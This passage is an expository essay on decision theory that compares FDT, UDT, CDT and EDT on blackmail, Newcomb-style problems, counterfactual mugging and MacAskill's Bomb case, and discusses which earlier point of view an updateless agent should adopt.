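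### How closely the threat follows the forecast

Whether a policy of refusing saves money depends on how much less often it attracts threats. Let *r* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse, and *p* the chance that he threatens someone who would pay. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of *r* × harm, and a policy of paying has an expected cost of *p* × demand. Refusing is therefore the cheaper policy only if

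*r* ÷ *p* < demand ÷ harm

If we take the ruin in Schwarz's example to be worth $1,000,000, the three threats give very different limits.

| | Demand | Harm | Refusing is cheaper if refusers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | Less than two-thirds as many threats as payers |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Less than one threat for every 1,000 to payers |
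| Schwarz's example | $1 | $1,000,000 | Less than one threat for every 1,000,000 to payers |

Consider first a blackmailer who threatens everyone who would pay but sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying, so the FDT agent refuses. She refuses even if she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged her, although at that point refusing will cost her $999,000 more than paying. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper says that she pays at 0.011%, but this seems to be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

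Schwarz's example is less troubling for FDT than it first appears. James points out in a 2022 comment that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If the demand is $1, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse, and nobody has good evidence that a real blackmailer is that accurate. Schwarz replies that FDT would still recommend refusing the dollar to a possible blackmailer who was reliable enough. He is right, and the Mechanical Blackmail shows that the objection doesn't depend on such extreme accuracy. In that case, at an error rate of 0.09%, FDT still recommends that someone lose $1,000,000 when she could settle the matter for $1,000.

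If a blackmailer threatens everybody and makes no forecasts, *r* and *p* are equal, so refusing does not attract fewer threats. Paying costs less than the harm, so an FDT agent pays, as a CDT agent does. She may also be unsure which kind of blackmailer she faces. Suppose he threatens everyone with probability *u* and otherwise threatens only those who would pay. With the sums in Counterfactual Blackmail, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × *u* and a policy of paying costs $100 million, so she should refuse if *u* is less than two-thirds.

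If she can tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart, FDT recommends that she pay the one who ignores forecasts and refuse the one who relies on them, even when he has mispredicted her response. The demand and the threatened harm may be the same in both cases. Schwarz thinks that how a situation arose generally has no bearing on what to do in it, so he should find the difference between the blackmailers as irrelevant as the fact that she would probably not have been blackmailed. A defender of FDT would consider the difference crucial, because a policy of refusing can prevent threats only from someone who responds to it.

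If victims pay only blackmailers who ignore forecasts, a blackmailer has a reason to ignore them. Suppose the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail keeps the $100 million whenever a victim pays and loses $150 million whenever one refuses. If a fraction *f* of his victims pay, threatening everyone earns him $100 million × *f* − $150 million × (1 − *f*) on average, which is a profit if more than 60% pay. If his victims are all FDT agents who pay anyone who ignores forecasts, he can set up a machine that threatens everyone and collect from them all.

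Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev that shows how moving first in this way can beat a better predictor. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent foresees it and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent should do worse because it can predict the other player.

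An FDT agent might avoid this result by asking why the blackmailer committed himself. Suppose he built the machine only because he had worked out that she would pay it. His commitment then depends on her policy, just as the original threat did. If she would refuse even machines like this one, he would not have built it, so by FDT's reasoning she should refuse. If he would have built it whatever she was like, her refusal could not have prevented the threat, and she should pay. She therefore has to know both that he ignores forecasts and how he came to do so. He has good reason to hide how it happened. If each of them has committed to ignore what the other would do, he plants the virus, she refuses to pay, and both lose $150 million.

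## Keeping to a policy after seeing the evidence

An FDT agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer is keeping to a policy that was best before the threat arrived. Blackmail is an awkward test of whether she should, because the blackmailer can change his methods once he knows how his victims think. Four other cases avoid this complication. In each, the agent knows how the past turned out, and the act that would now benefit her most is not the one she would have chosen in advance.

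### Four agents who know how things turned out

In Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent. Once the agent sees the million, the best act is to take both boxes. But before she sees the boxes, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 only when she sees the million has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for a policy of always taking both boxes.

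Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gets her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If she knows she will reason this way, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind. Her average loss is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if her policy is to keep the money, and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 if her policy is to pay.

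Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert does give exactly the payoffs for the boxes. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because someone who keeps the money betrays a person who saved her life. If so, the hitchhiker dilemma is weaker evidence for keeping to a policy than it seems, because gratitude and honesty would be reasons to pay even if the driver had made no prediction.

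In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. She has nobody to be grateful to, could not have committed herself to paying because she had not heard of the arrangement before the toss, and will never meet Omega again. Refusing saves her $100, but before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing.

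CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of either theory would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Omega makes the offer only once. If it kept coming back, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes, paying could improve her chances of getting the $10,000 next time, and even a CDT agent would count that in favour of paying.

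A commenter on Nesov's post suggests a more everyday version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left when its van reaches your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for $100. Another commenter thinks you owe it to him. This case differs from Omega's, though, because you will go on living next to Bob, and he has spent $100 on your behalf, while Omega has spent nothing. The hitchhiker's case differs too, since she is paying for a benefit she has received, while Omega's victim knows she will never receive hers.

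William MacAskill describes a much harsher case, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and put no bomb there if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

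With the bomb in front of you, the best act is to pay the $100. To find the best policy, suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing *V* dollars. If you would take Left even on seeing a bomb, you will see one only if the predictor makes a mistake, so this policy costs *V* × 10⁻²⁴ on average. A policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy as long as

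*V* × 10⁻²⁴ < $100, which means *V* < $10²⁶.

Taking Left stops being the best policy only if you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, or roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Someone who would not accept even the smallest chance of burning to death to save $100 should choose the policy of taking Right. But people who drive across town to save $100 accept a far greater risk of a painful death.

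MacAskill's predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you, but he does not say whether the simulation sees a bomb. If it sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so policy and act do not conflict. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity in a version called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecasts what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left.

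| | What the agent knows | Best act now | Best policy in advance | How much better the policy was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | The million is there | Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 | $979,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Pay | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Keep the $100 | Pay | $4,950 |
| Bomb | The bomb is in Left | Take Right | Take Left, if *V* < $10²⁶ | $100 − *V* × 10⁻²⁴ |

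### When the best policy and the best act differ

A policy π assigns an act π(*o*) to every observation *o* that the agent might make. An agent who chooses acts waits until she has observed *o* and then picks the act with the highest expected utility given *o*. An agent who chooses policies ranks them all by her beliefs from before the observation, and then does whatever the best one assigns to *o*. If cr₀ stands for those earlier beliefs, the value of a policy is

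EU(π) = Σ cr₀(*w* : π) · u(*w*)

The colon is the placeholder from Meacham's general formula, which evidential and causal theorists fill in differently. Both can choose a policy instead of an act, since that choice is separate from how they fill in the placeholder.

MacAskill objects that an agent who relies on her earlier beliefs will ignore what she has learned. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says she would have to choose avocado if she went by her earlier beliefs. Demski replies in the comments that the best policy, even by those beliefs, is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

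Demski's answer holds for most ordinary decisions. Suppose that her policy does not affect which observation she makes, and that what happens after an observation depends only on the act she then performs. The value of a policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(*o*) · EU(π(*o*) given *o*)

and she gets the highest total by choosing the best act for each observation separately. The best policy and the best act can differ only if one of these conditions fails. With the transparent boxes, in the desert and in Bomb, her policy affects what she is likely to observe, because someone forecasts it and acts on the forecast. In the mugging, the coin is fair whatever her policy is, but what she receives on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

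### Choosing a rule and setting the observation aside

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli separate the two disputes in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A causal graph has a node for each feature of a problem and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each feature, representing the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind the agent's decision *D* is her decision rule *R*. With transparent boxes, *R* influences the prediction, which influences what she sees and so what she decides. Her winnings *U* depend on both the prediction and the decision.

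The three main theories then calculate expected winnings as follows:

- EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, observation]
- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), observation]
- FDT: E[*U* | do(*R* = *r*)]

Here "do" means setting a node from outside, as when a coin toss determines the agent's choice. Unlike the CDT agent, the FDT agent chooses a rule instead of an act and leaves her observation out of the calculation.

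She has a reason to leave the $1,000 only if she compares rules instead of acts and also leaves what she saw out of the calculation. Suppose she sees the million and compares rules, but keeps her observation in the calculation. A rule of taking both boxes then gives her $1,001,000 and a rule of leaving the $1,000 gives her $1,000,000, so she takes both. If she leaves out the observation but still compares acts by their effects, taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more, because her act does not influence the prediction. Because she needs both changes, MacDermott and colleagues prefer to speak of "updatelessness" instead of policy selection.

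They also treat FDT as using a different kind of causation, in which changing the agent's rule changes the rule of anyone who runs the same program. Whether an agent accepts this kind of causation is independent of whether it is updateless, so they distinguish six theories.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
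| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The middle column depends only on whether the theory is updateless. So someone who doubts that it makes sense to imagine a fixed computation having a different output could still leave the $1,000, as an updateless CDT or EDT agent does. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it relies only on ordinary probabilities and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Any objection to leaving the $1,000 applies to all three updateless theories.

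Barnett defends a causal theory of this kind in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. He accepts that refusing to condition on one's observations is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give others reliable assurances. The hitchhiker needs to do this, but the person looking at the bomb has nobody left to assure.

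### Acting as if you had bound yourself

Meacham arrives at a similar theory by asking whether an agent's inability to bind herself excuses a decision theory's bad advice. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne say that it does. On their view, Eve's expulsion from Eden for eating infinitely many pieces of apple does not count against standard decision theory, because she would have stopped in time if she could have bound herself to do so.

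Meacham replies that this only means she would have been all right in some other situation. Being omniscient would also have helped her, but we do not excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who are not omniscient. He grants that the excuse would work if no decision rule could do better for an agent who cannot bind herself, but he describes one that can.

His rule has become known as cohesive decision theory, though the 2009 draft of his paper calls it "committal". It ranks the comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, by

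CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) · iu(*w*)

where CS is a strategy and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. She should perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem she now faces. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, had she been able to. She does not need willpower or foresight, and she need never have made a plan.

Readers of the draft asked Meacham why an agent should choose by credences she no longer holds. He answers that anyone who says she should do what is reasonable by her current credences assumes that standard decision theory defines what is reasonable, which is the point in dispute. If they are asking instead why we should believe the cohesive theory, he says we should believe it to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct. By that standard, a case like Bomb is a fair test of his theory.

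He admits that the theory has some counterintuitive consequences. For example, suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober, but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

### Wei Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai explains updateless decision theory (UDT) by asking readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI with access to its own source code and to a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to choose an output *Y*.

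McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement in which the algorithm works as follows.

1. Before using any input, it considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs.
2. It calculates the expected utility of implementing each one, EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *h*) · U(*h*), where M(*f*, *h*) is how likely it considers the course of events *h* if it implements *f*.
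3. It selects the mapping with the highest expected utility, *f*\*.
4. When it receives the input *X*, it returns *f*\*(*X*).

The algorithm never recalculates these expected utilities after receiving *X*. It uses *X* only to look up the action that the chosen mapping assigns to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer that FDT agents compare whole policies, although they mostly describe the agents as comparing acts. They say that this makes a difference only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

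If we fill Meacham's placeholder with conditional probabilities, cohesive decision theory and UDT agree about all four cases, but they differ in what is being chosen. Meacham's agent is one person choosing how she will act throughout her life. Dai's algorithm chooses how a computation will respond wherever it is run, which may include a predictor's model of the agent and any copies of her.

Because of this difference, the two theories give different advice if we fill Meacham's placeholder causally. Suppose that a predictor filled a transparent box before the agent was born. Her strategy cannot influence the forecast, so the causal version of cohesive decision theory recommends taking both boxes. It also recommends defecting against an exact copy of herself, because her strategy does not influence the copy's. Under UDT, the agent treats the forecast and the copy's choice as results of the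 computation whose output she is choosing, so she should leave the $1,000 and cooperate. Both theories also need a rule for which earlier beliefs the agent should use, and their rules may differ.

### A certain loss for the sake of what did not happen

MacAskill thinks that Bomb counts decisively against FDT. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would yield, should choose the act that yields the most. We need expected utility only when we are uncertain, and this agent is not. An FDT agent who takes Left violates this principle. So does anyone who leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million or gives Omega the $100.

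One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a principle about near certainty would do just as well. In Bomb, the agent does not even need to be nearly certain. If she thought there was only a 1% chance that the bomb was real, taking Left would still be worse in expectation than taking Right, as long as her life was worth more than $10,000.

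Schwarz raises a related problem for FDT's reasoning about blackmail. We usually evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it. But FDT recommends refusing because of the threats that never arrive, and so evaluates the act by looking at situations in which the agent does not perform it. Similarly, in Bomb, the policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb saves you $100 only when there is no bomb, and you die whenever you see one and follow the policy.

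Many people who would give Omega the $100 would not take Left in Bomb, but it is hard to find a principle that separates the two cases. The much greater loss in Bomb is not enough, because the calculation in favour of taking Left already includes the value of a life. They might say that an agent should keep to a policy only when she has benefited from it, which would explain why the hitchhiker should pay and why the agent in Bomb should not take Left. But then an agent should not pay Omega either. Nesov makes Omega's dilemma harder still by supposing that the coin is deterministic, so that in practically every possible course of events it lands tails and nobody receives the $10,000.

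### The reply that such agents almost never see a bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they feel some temptation to take both boxes when they imagine seeing them full. They resist it because agents who would give in find the second box empty in 99 cases out of 100. The odds are far more extreme in Bomb. Of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, we should expect one to see a bomb and the rest to save $100.

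This is a good reason to be someone who would take Left. It also gives a person who sees the bomb a reason to doubt her beliefs about the predictor. If she is someone who would take Left, she should see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases, and it may be more likely that the predictor put a bomb in everyone's box. Let *δ* be the chance, judged in advance, that the bomb is there whatever she would do. A policy of taking Left then costs at least *δ* × *V*. If her life is worth $10 million to her, taking Right is the better policy once *δ* is more than 1 in 100,000. So in any realistic version of the case, an updateless agent would probably take Right as well.

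MacAskill, however, stipulates that the predictor works as described. If the person facing the bomb accepts this, learning how unlucky she is does not help her decide. She still has to take one of the boxes, and the people who found Left empty give her no reason to prefer it unless their savings should count in her decision.

In another of Schwarz's cases, an FDT agent cannot appeal to rarity. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and she would much rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Every FDT agent in her position has a miserable life, not just one in a trillion trillion. Defenders could say that she accepts misery in exchange for a life she values, as the hitchhiker pays for her rescue.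 But the driver rescued the hitchhiker because of a prediction about what she would do, whereas the father made no prediction about his daughter. Since no policy of hers could have influenced her father, an updateless CDT agent would decline to have children.

### The reply that she may be the simulation

Defenders of taking Left can also reuse the argument that an agent who is being blackmailed may be only the blackmailer's simulation of her. MacAskill's predictor ran a simulation of the agent, and if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, then an agent who sees a bomb may be the simulated one. In that case, her taking Left would lead the predictor to leave the real Left box empty.

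This argument works well for the mugging. Suppose Omega simulates asking the agent for the money if the coin lands heads, and asks her in reality if it lands tails. When she hears the request, she should think it equally likely that she is simulated or real. Paying gains the real agent $10,000 in the first case and loses her $100 in the second, so its expected value is $4,950, the same as the policy's was in advance. Even a CDT agent would pay, as long as she cared about the real agent's money.

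In Bomb, though, the chance that she is the simulation depends on which box she is disposed to take. The simulation always sees a bomb. If she is disposed to take Left, the real agent sees a bomb in only one of a trillion trillion cases, so on seeing a bomb she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. Taking Left is then very unlikely to kill her and very likely to keep the bomb out of the real agent's box. If she is disposed to take Right, the real agent sees a bomb nearly every time, so she has about an even chance of being real. Taking Left would then be as likely to kill her as to save the real agent $100.

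By causal reasoning, therefore, the person facing the bomb should take whichever box she already expects to take. This is advice about her own situation, but it only endorses her expectation. She also has to care about the real agent even if she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she will reason that she loses nothing by taking Right if she is simulated, and that taking Left will kill her if she is real. In any case, the predictor in Bomb* does not need to run a simulation, so a critic can restate the objection without one.

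### The reply that we should judge the policy

Demski thinks taking Left needs no defence beyond showing that it is the best policy. He says UDT gets the most utility in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility by its own prior. By that measure taking Left is not bizarre, because it is optimal under the same probabilities MacAskill uses to describe the problem. Demski also holds that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". The construction of Bomb includes the predictor and her error rate, so he would judge agents by how they do across all the situations it can produce. In most of those situations, agents who would take Left face no bomb.

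Anyone who accepts this standard can say that the person facing the bomb should take Left. But MacAskill finds it unconvincing to judge a choice by how the agent does in possible worlds that she is not in. Requiring a construction does not settle the matter either. We could run the predictor on an enormous number of people, keep only those who see a bomb, and compare how they do from then on. This construction is also well specified, and the agents who take Right survive.

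Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though you had. In their transparent-box problem, an agent who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 has behaved predictably, and the predictor has rewarded her for it. The argument does not help someone who is looking at the bomb, because the predictor expected her to take Right. If she takes Left, she does what she would have committed to do, but she does not do it predictably.

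*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by pointing out that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, however, the prediction has to match the act only if the predictor has made no mistake. The dependence explains why people who would take Left so rarely see a bomb. If you see one and then take Left, the prediction was wrong in your case.

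*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes a hypothetical person facing the bomb who works out that she would have committed herself to taking Left, reaches for Right in terror, and finally takes Left because she cannot bear to betray her past self. The post presents this as loyalty to a commitment rather than as a claim about rational choice. Loyalty could move her to take Left, but only if she values it more than her life. She would then be like Schwarz's proud victim of blackmail, and CDT would also recommend taking Left.

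## Which earlier point of view should count

An agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million follows the rule of doing what she would have committed herself to do. But that rule is incomplete until we say when she would have made the commitment and what she would have believed then.

In the counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega tells the agent about the coin, the prize and the result all at once. To work out that a policy of paying was worth $4,950, we imagined her knowing the arrangement but not the result. She was never in that position. We constructed it by letting her keep some of what she knows and forget the rest, and there are several places we could have her look from:

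- the moment just before she made the relevant observation
- the moment when she began to exist
- a prior, or starting set of beliefs, that contains no evidence at all
- the present moment, with a commitment that covers only what comes later

A CDT agent who writes her own successor does so from her present point of view, while Meacham's cohesive decision theory uses the agent's initial credences. Two variants of the mugging show how the four answers differ.

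### A coin that fell before she was born

Suppose Omega tossed the coin a century before the agent was born. She hears about the arrangement as an adult, and learns at the same time that the coin landed tails.

A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that in any concrete problem, we need only imagine that the agent committed herself before the experience from which she learned she would face it. In XOR Blackmail, she would commit before the letter arrives, but possibly after the termites do, because she doesn't yet know about them. On this view, the age of Omega's coin is irrelevant, and she should pay, because the day before Omega spoke to her she didn't know how the coin had landed.

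But she might not get all the news at once. Suppose she read years ago in a museum that a certain old coin had landed tails, and Omega only now explains what the toss was for. A policy of paying would have been worth −$100 just before the explanation, when she already knew the result, but $4,950 just before the museum visit, when she did not. The rule therefore has to specify which piece of news is the relevant observation.

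If she looks from the beginning of her life instead, she should pay in both versions, because she was not born knowing how the coin had landed. This approach works less well for an agent that starts out knowing the result. Suppose one program has the result stored in its memory when someone switches it on, and an otherwise identical program reads the result from a file a second later. If we go by their initial beliefs, the first program should refuse and the second should pay, but it is hard to see why learning the result a second later should make a difference.

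A prior with no evidence also leaves out the stored result, so by that prior both programs should pay, as long as it treats the coin as fair and contains nothing that outweighs the $4,950. Philosophers sometimes call such a prior an "ur-prior". Meacham notes in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* that authors who base rules for revising beliefs on ur-priors have understood those rules in different ways.

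From the present moment, she should refuse. She knows that the coin landed tails, so committing herself to pay could only cost her $100.

Whether she would have committed to paying before she heard the result of the toss depends on her decision theory. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would commit only if Omega had not yet studied her. If Omega had made its forecast before she was born, committing would just cost her $50 on average. An EDT agent would commit in either case. The CDT agent's choice therefore depends on when Omega gets its information about her. The toss is not the origin of the dilemma, since it does not reflect how she would choose.

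### A digit of pi

Omega could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid $100 had the digit been odd. The digit is odd, and Omega asks for the $100. The digit could never have been even, whereas a coin that landed tails might have landed heads, at least if the world is not deterministic. The agent would therefore be paying for the sake of something that was always impossible.

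Just before Omega told her, she had presumably not worked out the digit. Let *c* be her credence at that time that it was odd. A policy of paying was then worth

(1 − *c*) × $10,000 − *c* × $100,

which is more than zero as long as *c* is below about 99%. So she should pay unless she was already nearly certain of the digit. The same goes for her beliefs when she began to exist, although it may be unclear what those were. A program that comes with a working pi calculator has everything it needs to find the digit, but it does not have the answer until it runs the calculation.

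The prior with no evidence gives the most surprising result: an agent who forgets everything she has ever observed should refuse to pay, while one who forgets only what Omega has just told her should pay. In standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has probability 1 whatever the evidence, so under this prior the digit is already certain and a policy of paying is worth −$100. To make paying the better policy under the evidence-free prior, we would have to allow uncertainty about mathematics, and then decide how much calculation to build into the prior.

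| Point of view | Old coin | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| Just before she learned the result | Pay | Pay, unless she had worked out the digit |
| When she began to exist | Pay, unless she began with the result | Pay, unless she began with the digit |
| A prior with no evidence | Pay, if nothing else in the prior outweighs it | Refuse, if the prior contains all of mathematics |
| The present, once she knows the result | Refuse | Refuse |

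A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) suggests that an agent should update on what she calculates but not on what she observes. She would then pay in the coin case and refuse in the digit case. The commenter likes this rule because it never gives the agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and accepts that she will do badly if muggings based on mathematics are common.

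Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, replies that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of information. For instance, if the agent reads the digit off a friend's calculator, she learns a mathematical truth by looking at a screen. The commenter answers that we can define an agent who updates only on calculations she performs herself. That makes the line sharper, but this agent would pay if she had read the digit and refuse if she had worked it out, which seems as arbitrary as the difference between the two programs.

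### Looking from too far back

Even people willing to give up a guaranteed $100 for the sake of a good policy worry that it is unclear whose beliefs should determine it. An agent who returns to her own earlier beliefs has to decide how far back to go. As a child she knew very little and may have belonged to a religion she now rejects, so she has no obvious reason to be bound by what she would have chosen then. If she goes back to before her birth, she has to imagine a mind with no history and decide what it would know, including whether it would know any logic. If she gives her younger self better information, she has to decide which facts to add without adding the ones she is supposed to forget.

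The instruction to do what one would have committed to earlier does not specify which earlier position to use, and different positions can favor different policies. If Parfit's hitchhiker chooses a policy once she is stranded in the desert, the best one is to pay the driver. If she chooses it before the trip, it might be better to refuse all lifts, so that she would be less inclined to take foolish trips into the desert.

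Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) shows how a broad prior can cause problems for an updateless agent. Suppose her prior gives some probability to living in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence in the ordinary way. She in fact lives on Earth, and Omega asks her for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth $1 billion to her and her prior probability of living among them is one in 100,000, a policy of refusing is worth about $10,000, while a policy of paying is worth less than $5,000. She therefore refuses. Seeing that she is on Earth does not change her decision, because her policy already takes account of what she would do on seeing it.

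One commenter objects that ordinary agents have the same problem, since someone might give up apples for life because of a prior belief that a god rewards abstainers after death. Demski replies that such an agent can at least use evidence to become less confident that the god exists. Another commenter points out that a policy may be punished in as many imaginary worlds as it is rewarded in. Demski concedes that he overstated the problem, but doubts that the punishments and rewards would fully cancel out.

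Demski also describes an Omega who comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted she would pay on tails. If paying was the best policy for one week, it was the best policy for every week, so an updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened. Demski expects many readers to lose patience at some point, and sooner if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some of his commenters would go on paying. One of them wonders whether, in the case of pi, the agent should stop on the day she would have learned the digit without Omega.

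One compromise is to let the point of view move forward while keeping it some way behind the present. Demski calls this Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to beliefs that include her older observations but not her most recent ones, and every observation eventually counts as old. If the delay is a year, she pays Omega every week for a year and then stops. She also eventually stops obeying the lizards. Demski does not claim that rationality requires this, and the rule does not fix the length of the delay.

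Someone might object that an agent who updates at all, however late, will wish she could rewrite herself so as not to. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave herself unchanged either. A commenter gives a reason to think she would change herself, since her later decisions may be correlated with different things from her present ones. For example, a human programmer's choice about what an AI should do probably resembles the choices of other humans, whereas the AI's own choice a thousand years later probably resembles those of other advanced AIs. The programmer might not want the AI to act on correlations that the programmer's choice lacks. Demski replies that any proof will need some assumption to rule out such cases, and that an assumption ruling out this one may be acceptable.

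His main argument is that we do not know which prior an updateless agent should use, so we should at least be willing to learn which one is right. If we built an updateless machine and were unsure which of two priors better represented human beliefs, we would want it to find out and switch to that prior rather than keep weighing both forever. A commenter replies that working out what our priors should be is a task for philosophy, and that the examples show little about learning. This reply is compatible with his argument, since an agent who improves her view of priors through philosophical reflection still has to decide whether to apply it to commitments she has already made.

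### Revising a policy when a new possibility comes to mind

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. This is different from learning that the coin landed tails, which she had always known was possible. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to her original plan. An *open-minded* agent works out which prior she should have started with if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and then follows the best policy according to that prior.

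Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. If he swerves and she keeps going, she gets 0. If he keeps going and she swerves, she gets −1. If neither swerves, they crash and she gets −10.

A normal predictor forecasts Alice's reply perfectly. He keeps going if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would not. Her best policy is therefore never to swerve. But there might also be a "crazy" predictor who keeps going whatever she would do. If *p* is the prior probability that she faces him, her options are worth:

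- Never swerving: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*
- Swerving if the predictor keeps going: −1

Swerving is the better policy if *p* is more than one in ten.

Now suppose it had never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She has settled on never swerving, and is astonished when the predictor keeps going. She now realises that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks how likely she should have considered a crazy predictor at the start. If she decides on one half, then never swerving was worth −5 and swerving was worth −1, so she swerves.

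Alice is still updateless, because her revised prior ignores what the predictor has just done. An agent who used that evidence would swerve no matter how rare crazy predictors were, because she can see that the predictor won't swerve. If Alice decides that the prior probability of a crazy predictor should have been one in twenty, she keeps going and crashes.

Open-mindedness also handles the mugging, even though the agent never knew about the arrangement without knowing how the coin landed. Omega's offer is a possibility she had not considered. She can add it to her original prior, with the coin still equally likely to land either way, and conclude that she should pay.

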